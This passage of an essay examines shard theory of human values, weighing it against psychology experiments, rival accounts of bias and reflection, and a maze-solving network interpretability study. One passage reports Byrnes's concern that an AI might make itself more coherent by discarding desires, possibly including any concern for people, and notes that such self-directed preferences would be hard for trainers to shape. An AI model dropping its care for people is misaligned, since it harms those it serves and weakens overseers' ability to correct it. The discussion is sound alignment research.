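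But anyone who thinks people respond to pressure and to visible suffering would also expect the results in the table. Researchers disagree about why the pressure works. An analysis described in The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* holds that many participants were "engaged followers" who believed in the research and were proud to have contributed. Milgram thought that people under orders stop feeling responsible. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) tested his view by telling volunteers to kill bugs in a coffee grinder, a task the researchers had faked. More people went ahead when the experimenter demanded it than when he only asked, yet those who obeyed still said they felt responsible. This counts against Milgram's explanation, but it fits a learned habit of obedience and a conscious sense of obligation equally well.

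The latest reanalysis is hard to reconcile with several of these views. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of the original recordings, as Petrova (2026) recounts in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed this procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Participants who eventually quit had broken it in only 30.6% of theirs.

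People who believed in the science should have taken more care over the memory test. A general habit of following instructions should have applied to all five steps, but the only step the obedient participants did reliably was the one that hurt the learner. Perhaps they had learned something narrower, such as doing whatever the person in charge will insist on, since the experimenter rarely corrected the other mistakes. Or they may have been too stressed to keep track. The tapes can't settle this because they record only what people did and said.

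*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reports that participants can become less obedient when they first teach the learner the material instead of only testing him on it. Shard theory would lead us to expect this, because most people have learned to look after someone they are teaching. The result would be stronger evidence for shard theory if the effect were larger in people with more of that experience, such as parents and schoolteachers.

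### Sunk costs

People often continue a project because of what they have already put into it, even when switching would serve them better. Pope and Turner give two reasons. The shards that favor the current activity are already active, so they have more influence than usual. The benefits of continuing are also concrete and immediate, while those of the alternative are only imagined.

Pope and Turner then cite a pigeon experiment that seems to contradict them. Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe (2012), in *Sunk Cost*, trained pigeons to peck a green key 30 times for food or a red key 10 times for the same food. The experimenters interrupted the birds partway through the 30 pecks and let them choose between finishing on green and switching to red. After 10 pecks, a bird needed 20 more on green but only 10 on red. In the fourth experiment, four birds chose green 76.5% of the time at that point,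 although they preferred red before starting on either key.

For another four birds, the "uncorrelated" group, the researchers made the work remaining independent of the work already done. However many times a bird had already pecked green, it then needed a randomly chosen 10, 15, 20 or 30 more pecks. These birds strongly preferred red every time.

Being in the middle of an activity isn't enough to keep an animal at it, since the uncorrelated birds didn't stay on green, even though both groups had just been pecking it and could see the two keys. The amount of work remaining doesn't explain the difference either. After 10 pecks, the uncorrelated birds faced an average of 18.75 more on green, slightly fewer than the 20 the other birds chose to make.

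The first group had learned that pecking green brought food closer, and the second had learned that it didn't. So the result counts against the essay's two reasons but fits its broader claim that past reward shapes choice. A later pigeon experiment supports this reading, since its birds showed the bias only if they had previously received food after putting effort into the more demanding option. Pope and Turner say they may have analyzed the experiment wrongly, and they doubt that any theory could explain every finding about biases. They seem to have conceded more than they needed to, although with four birds in each group, the result is limited evidence.

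The pigeon results are a bigger problem for a well-known rival explanation. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that only adult humans commit the sunk cost fallacy, because they overapply a cultural rule against waste. Pattison and colleagues mention other explanations that would apply to both humans and pigeons, such as an aversion to losing what one has invested, or a tendency to value food more after working harder for it.

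### Money now and money later

Many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but would also take $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365. The gap is one day in both cases. Suppose a person values money a day away at a constant fraction d of its value now. The first choice means that

500 > 505d, so d < 500/505 ≈ 0.990

and the second means that

505d³⁶⁶ > 500d³⁶⁵, so d > 500/505 ≈ 0.990.

No number can be both. The first choice alone would be odd for someone with a constant d, because a daily factor of 0.990 compounds to less than 0.03 over a year. That person would give up $500 a year from now for about $13 today.

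Pope and Turner propose that offers for today activate different shards from offers for next year. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain why the shards activated by offers for today should be the impatient ones. They admit they have no satisfying explanation yet, though they strongly suspect a good one exists.

Hyperbolic discounting, a standard rival explanation, needs only one extra assumption, that an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Anyone with k above 0.01 takes $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but for every positive k the $505 wins when both dates are a year later. The formula also describes choices by pigeons and rats reasonably well. It doesn't explain where the curve comes from, but unlike shard theory so far, it predicts how choices will change as the delays vary.

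Brain scans have not shown that separate systems are involved. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues found that some regions connected to the dopamine system were more active when one of the options was immediate, which suggests a separate system for impatience. But in 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher reported that activity in much the same regions tracked how much each person valued delayed money too. This fits better with a single estimate of value that falls with delay.

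Pope and Turner apply the rule to two more biases. One is projection bias, as when people who have just eaten choose healthier food for next week than hungry people do. Pope and Turner attribute this to which food-related shards are active when people choose. The other is framing effects, which they explain by saying that different wordings of a question activate different shards and so produce different answers.

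### What the theory rules out

A fair worry is that shard theory could explain anything. If people help more, an altruism-shard was active, and if they help less, it wasn't. Pope and Turner address this with a made-up claim that people surrounded by tall sunflowers become timid and are then easier to sell things to. They ask which past rewards could have produced this. People may have learned to enjoy looking at sunflowers, but nothing in an ordinary life would reward being timid near them, so the theory implies that no such shard exists.

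Shard theory can rule out only a general tendency to be timid around sunflowers, and only if we know what people's histories have in common. It can't rule out this timidity in one person, who might have had frightening childhood experiences around sunflowers. In the real cases above, Pope and Turner started with a known bias and then looked for a history that would explain it. The sunflower example also starts from a known fact, that people aren't generally timid around sunflowers.

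When a reader asked for experimentally testable predictions, Turner answered that the best way to falsify the theory is to test its assumptions. The theory would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, or if most of our motives came from specialized inborn machinery. He added that shards are sensitive to a person's past, so the theory permits a wide range of values, as it should given how much people differ.

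Shard theory's assumptions could all be true of a brain that learns one overall estimate of value and has no separate shards, so confirming them would not confirm the theory. Researchers can control an animal's history of reward, which is hard to do with people. They could choose which situations to reward and then predict where the behavior will be strongest. The pigeon experiments come close to this.

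The review *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with what psychologists know about learning. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the kind of learning by which Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the footsteps of the assistant who fed them. It mainly criticizes the theory for leaving out top-down influences, which may make learning less tied to the situation where it happened.

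Instructions are a clear case of such an influence. In 2001 Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told people that they might get a shock when a certain colored square appeared. The volunteers showed signs of fear when it did, although none ever received a shock. Shard theory can partly explain this, since it counts thoughts as part of the context and the world model can learn from what people hear. But if a sentence can have the same effect as many painful experiences, a record of someone's past rewards will be a poorer guide to their values than the essay suggests.

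### A test in a maze-solving network

An artificial network is easier to study because researchers can know its whole reward history and look inside it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network got a reward each time it reached the cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

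The team then placed the cheese anywhere and kept 5,239 runs in which the network had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. The network tended to go for the cheese when the cheese was close.

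Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. The distances alone don't establish this, since a person who goes to the closer of two stores has just one goal, to shop without walking far. The straight-line distance is better evidence, because walls make it irrelevant to how long the trip takes. If it still affects the network's choice, the sight of nearby cheese seems to attract the network, much as people are more likely to help a child they can see. But this result is the least certain. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and across 13 networks with different training regions, the estimated effect was zero in three and in the opposite direction in one.

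Another result from the comparison between networks fits shard theory well. Two networks had trained with the cheese always in the corner square or within a two-by-two block there, and neither pursued cheese well outside the corner. The networks that had found cheese over a wider area did, so what the networks came to pursue depended on where they had found reward.

The team also looked inside the network for the source of its cheese-seeking. The network has 128 grids of numbers at its halfway point, and high values in 11 of them marked where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced these 11 with grids from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids was often enough to draw the network to a spot the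 researchers had picked. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the 11 grids are only part of the mechanism.

Another edit made the network ignore cheese, and a third drew it more strongly to the corner. Both edits worked when applied together, which suggests that the pulls toward the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate. Turner thinks his team found the shards it was looking for, with the individual grids as subshards. But the edit that suppressed cheese-seeking usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. It may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese, in which case we learn little from it about the pull toward cheese.

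The experiment shows that one of the theory's central claims about people is possible. A learner that starts out random and gets one simple reward can end up drawn to different things in different situations, including a corner that was never the source of reward. The experiment does not show whether brains start out random enough for this to happen, because the network's designers made it start out random. The network also had only one kind of reward and was not trained to predict what it would see next, so the experiment did not test how several inborn rewards and a world model would combine.

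In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices came closer to fitting a single consistent ranking. This is some evidence against strongly context-dependent values, which would make such a ranking harder to find. But most of the questions had much the same format, and shard theory implies inconsistency mainly when the situation changes.

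## How values conflict, bargain and change on reflection

Someone who is trying to eat less sugar may avoid the sweets aisle because she knows that if she sees the chocolate, she will probably buy some. In Pope and Turner's account, her world model includes predictions about her own behavior, so the shards that favor her health bid against any route through the shop that she expects to end in chocolate. Her sweets-shard barely bids while she is still among the vegetables, because nothing there activates it, so the health shards decide her route.

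People with good self-control may rely on this a lot. In 2012 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues had 205 adults wear beepers for a week and report their desires when the beepers went off. Those who scored high on self-control reported fewer conflicts between their desires and goals, and resisted desires less often. This may be because they arranged their days well, or just because they had weaker cravings.

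An animal can also avoid temptation without several shards or a model of itself. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green found in 1972 that pigeons prefer two seconds of grain now to four seconds after a short wait, but commit to the larger reward if they can do so far enough in advance. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this with a single curve relating a reward's value to its delay.

### Endorsing a value

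Pope and Turner use "value" broadly enough to include both a fear of spiders and love for one's children, though most people would want to keep only the love. On their view, people endorse a value when the shards that influence their thinking about their own values bid to keep it. Suppose someone offers a father a pill that would end his love for his daughter. He predicts that he would neglect her afterward, so the shard that formed around caring for her bids against taking the pill.

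A fear of spiders makes a person jump back from a spider, but it does not favor futures in which she is still afraid. Other shards favor losing the fear, perhaps because she wants to garden, so she books an appointment with a therapist. When the therapist brings out a spider, the fear may still outweigh those shards.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a similar account in 1971. His unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is just another desire, and asked why it should have special authority. His objection also applies to shards. Some may influence planning more than others only because they formed around abstract thinking, which doesn't make them any more the person's own. Pope and Turner can accept this, since they are explaining how people come to endorse values, not which values people should endorse.

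None of this requires sophisticated shards, and Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are no more goal-directed than a bacterium or a thermostat. Their essay also leaves out moral philosophy, imitation and culture. Imitation and culture are large omissions, because people seem to learn much of what they think about fairness and loyalty from how others talk about them. Udell does address moral philosophy, but his account requires much more sophisticated shards.

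### Udell's negotiating shards

In *Shard Theory*, Udell starts with shards that are little more than reflexes. He thinks the larger ones, which combine many subshards, become intelligent enough for us to model them as negotiating with each other. They are confined to one brain and can affect each other only through their connections, the person's actions, and what the brain practices predicting.

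Udell's main example is someone with an offer from a top law school. She dislikes her egotistical streak and expects a career in prestigious law to reward it repeatedly. Her egotism-shard would then grow, and in ten years she would make different choices. Her other shards can still outweigh it, so she turns the offer down, although the money would have served many of her goals. Udell thinks her refusal would be mysterious if people had a fixed utility function, because the school would then be only a means to an end.

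"The Shard Theory of Human Values" also explains why most people refuse heroin even though they know how rewarding it is. They predict that the drug would build a powerful shard for taking more of it, and that everything else they care about would suffer.

A commenter on Udell's post pointed out that any agent protecting its goals would also refuse heroin. Someone who cares only about helping her sister, and expects heroin to replace that goal with a craving, will refuse it for her sister's sake without any bargaining. Her refusal is puzzling only if we assume that goals can't change. The commenter also described a brain whose individual shards are too simple to strategize but act together as one planner, because reward has strengthened this coordination. That brain would refuse heroin too. Udell's examples count against the idea that people simply pursue reward, but they don't show that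 shards negotiate.

A personal rule such as "dessert only on Sundays" looks more like a bargain, because each side gives something up. But the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains such rules as bargains between a person's present and future selves, so even a real bargain might be between those selves rather than between shards.

Udell also gives an example of shards negotiating badly, in which a drinker may avoid bars for weeks and then binge. The shards that oppose drinking steer the drinker away from anything that would activate the alcohol-shard, but one unexpected drink at a party can still activate it.

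Lee Robins's research on American soldiers who served in Vietnam supports the role of context. About a fifth of the enlisted men she studied said they had been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam, but only about 5% of those men became addicted again in their first year home. They had left the places where they used drugs and the people they used them with, but heroin was also more expensive and harder to find at home.

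### Moral philosophy as a search for one rule

Udell extends the idea of negotiation to moral reasoning. We can call the situations in which a shard is active its domain. Udell suggests that shards might do better by settling on a single rule for the person to follow whichever of them is active. Every capable shard has to get what it favors within its own domain. If Dᵢ is the domain of shard i, and aᵢ(x) is what that shard favors doing in situation x, then the rule f must satisfy

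f(x) = aᵢ(x) for every shard i and every x in Dᵢ.

Outside all the domains, f can be anything. Udell thinks this looks a lot like what moral philosophers do when they test theories against their intuitions, hoping to find one that agrees with all of them. He adds that they have not found one so far.

Udell's condition suggests why. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend and passes a car accident on the way. If one shard favors keeping the promise and another favors stopping to help, no rule can satisfy both. If the shards' domains never overlapped, a rule would be trivial to find, because "Do whatever the active shard favors" would meet the condition, and the person already does that. Philosophers want something simpler than a list of their intuitions, but the condition doesn't require simplicity.

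Udell calls the cases outside every domain "undetermined and unimportant". Nobody grew up getting rewards for decisions about whether to create trillions of barely happy people, so two people with identical shards could adopt different rules about it. But such cases sometimes become real. When ventilators came into use, doctors had to decide whether to switch one off while the patient's heart was still beating, a choice no earlier generation had faced. People may end up deciding real cases by rules they adopted without much thought when the cases were imaginary.

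### Shards and utility functions

Udell thinks of shards as the terms of a compressed utility function. A full utility function ranks all possible worlds consistently, which is far more than a brain can store, so the brain keeps a version with only a few terms. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the person would behave roughly as if maximizing a blend of those terms.

Pope and Turner insist that values and utility functions are different kinds of thing. A utility function scores outcomes, and the scores don't depend on the context in which a person considers them. A value in their sense is active in some contexts and not in others. A reflex to grab a visible juice pouch doesn't rank worlds at all. Turner also objected to Udell that even a ranking of worlds assumes too much. The theorems used to argue for consistent preferences don't specify what the preferences must be about, which could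 be states of the world, whole histories or something else.

Turner thinks that many minds made of shards would come to resemble utility maximizers if they had enough time and could change themselves. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it ends up with fewer diamonds and less time for dogs. Both shards would do better under a policy that prevented this, and the agent could adopt a utility function to make decisions without such waste. It would reject any utility function whose foreseeable results seemed absurd to its present shards. The critic Wei Dai replied that the shards might not be very smart and might pick a bad utility function by mistake.

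Udell thinks the utility function exists from the start in compressed form, while Turner thinks the agent constructs it later. On Udell's view, there may already be an answer to what someone wants in a case she has never considered, whereas on Turner's she may have to create one.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Udell's puzzle about adults who learn from old mistakes also arises when people revise their values by thought alone. A reader asked how this differs from the law school case, where thinking also changes what the person does. Udell answered that in the law school case only the plan changes and the shards keep their strength, whereas reflection seems to weaken a shard immediately. He considered denying that this happens, and said he was unsure whether people can remove a value by reflection alone.

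Phobias suggest that reasoning alone often can't change a shard. Most people with a fear of spiders know that the spider in the bath is harmless, but they are still afraid of it. Psychologists usually treat the fear by having people approach real spiders step by step, which is what we would expect if shards change mainly through experience.

Moral arguments sometimes do change behavior. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment with 1,332 students in philosophy classes. Some read about and discussed the ethics of eating meat, and the rest did the same for charitable giving. The share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other. The students did more than reflect on their own, since they talked with classmates and could watch a video. Still, the change followed just one reading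 and one class, after many years of enjoying meat.

A shard formed in an afternoon should lose to one that has been growing since childhood. One reader who liked the theory proposed that people also have a planner, which learns to produce plans that satisfy the shards as a whole. An argument could change which plans the planner predicts will satisfy them, so behavior would change quickly while the shards stayed the same. Byrnes's learned predictors offer another explanation of such quick changes. If the thought of a suffering pig triggers a predictor for distress, the thought itself could act as a penalty on ordering pork.

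Turner tries to use credit assignment in his own life. When a friend praises something he wrote, he goes back over the careful thinking that made the work good instead of dwelling on the friend's approval. He hopes, on what he calls a hunch, that the good feeling will then strengthen that thinking rather than a desire for praise.

### Whether every value survives

Byrnes warned that reflection may erase some of a person's values instead of leading to a bargain in which each keeps some influence. He was worried about an AI that makes itself more coherent by getting rid of some of its desires, possibly including any concern for people. He compared this to how many of us would delete our taste for junk food, or our selfishness, if we could. One reader said he would probably keep a handful of ambitions and throw out the rest.

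One response to Byrnes was that the learning process that forms desires also shapes how they interact, so trainers could steer those interactions too. Byrnes agreed about the process but thought that an AI's preferences about its own preferences would be harder to shape. A trainer can guess what an AI is thinking about when it is attending to something in front of it, and reward it accordingly, but would need to read its thoughts when it is examining its own desires.

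In the discussion of Udell's overview, someone asked what would stop some shards from extinguishing others. The reply was that people do have many values. This is weak evidence, because people have never been able to edit their own brains at will.

Some shard theorists expect that shards capable of planning will take control. A health-shard that keeps someone out of candy stores also keeps the candy-shard from getting more reward. In Chan's softmax formula, if one shard's bid keeps rising while another's stays fixed, the second shard's share of decisions shrinks toward zero. Chan expects agents to become more coherent over time but doubts that this requires a takeover. Shards might also merge or reconcile their differences. A shard that goes without reward may not fade much. Mark Bouton and others have shown that rats that have stopped responding to a signal in one box often respond again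 when they return to the box where they first learned the response.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo complains that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates a common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics. He is interested in how heuristics combine into parts that pursue goals, and how those parts combine into a coherent agent. He thinks Pope and Turner neglect this because they are so determined to show that people are not utility maximizers. Another critic also noticed that nobody explains how shards develop from rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" into rational bargainers that negotiate with each other.

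Ngo proposes his own account in *Value systematization* (2023). He defines value systematization as the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. People weigh the simplicity of the new value against "conservatism", the wish to preserve their existing values. Ngo's account includes a preference for simplicity, which Udell's condition lacks.

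On Ngo's account, shards may form coalitions that leave some of them with almost no power. Suppose someone values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian and concludes that honesty matters only when it is useful. Ngo thinks this person may start lying whenever it helps. On Udell's model, the honesty-shard would never have accepted a rule that allowed this.

One reader asked why anybody would make this trade, since a person who values three things can use a fourth that summarizes them as a shortcut and still care about the original three. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. A person who values honesty may have no settled view on what counts as lying, and working one out can change the value. This is plausible for hard cases, but people can also handle those by adding exceptions, as chess players do when their rules of thumb conflict.

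Ngo notes that people systematize their morals much more than their taste in food. A reader added that, according to psychologist Jonathan Haidt, educated Westerners are especially likely to justify moral judgments by pointing to harm. The urge to systematize may therefore be learned, perhaps from teachers who reward students for consistent arguments. That would fit easily with shard theory, and would make the outcome of reflection depend a good deal on a person's schooling.

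### What counts as a shard

These accounts are hard to check without a way to find shards. Chan wrote in December 2022 that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying one in an agent, and that he could not pick them out in himself. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) accepts that learners store behaviors that have brought reward, but asks why those behaviors should split into separate shards. One proposal was to treat shards as clusters in a continuous spread of tendencies. The edges of a shard and the number of parties to any negotiation would then be partly a matter of choice.

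*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) raises a related difficulty by arguing that a single human value is not one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend after many years may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, because the habits that made up the friendship are gone. A shard spread across the brain can still fit Pope and Turner's definition, since they group influences by the rewards that produced them, but it is harder to see how such a shard could negotiate as a unit.

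*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* finds that shard theory makes too few concrete, formal predictions to count yet as a theory of how artificial agents acquire values. Turner conceded some of this in a reply to Ngo, saying that he had written about how coherent agents emerge but agreeing that a substantial gap remained. He had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew this material, or that they had invented it themselves, and he felt they had not understood it. He also thought it made little sense to build more theory before checking whether real systems have several context-dependent goals, so he turned to experiments like the one with the maze network.

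In October 2024, Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct. He wished he had set out its claims one by one, so that people could criticize them more easily, and that he had called it the "shard frame". He thought a formal theory was possible and hoped to supervise someone else's work on it.
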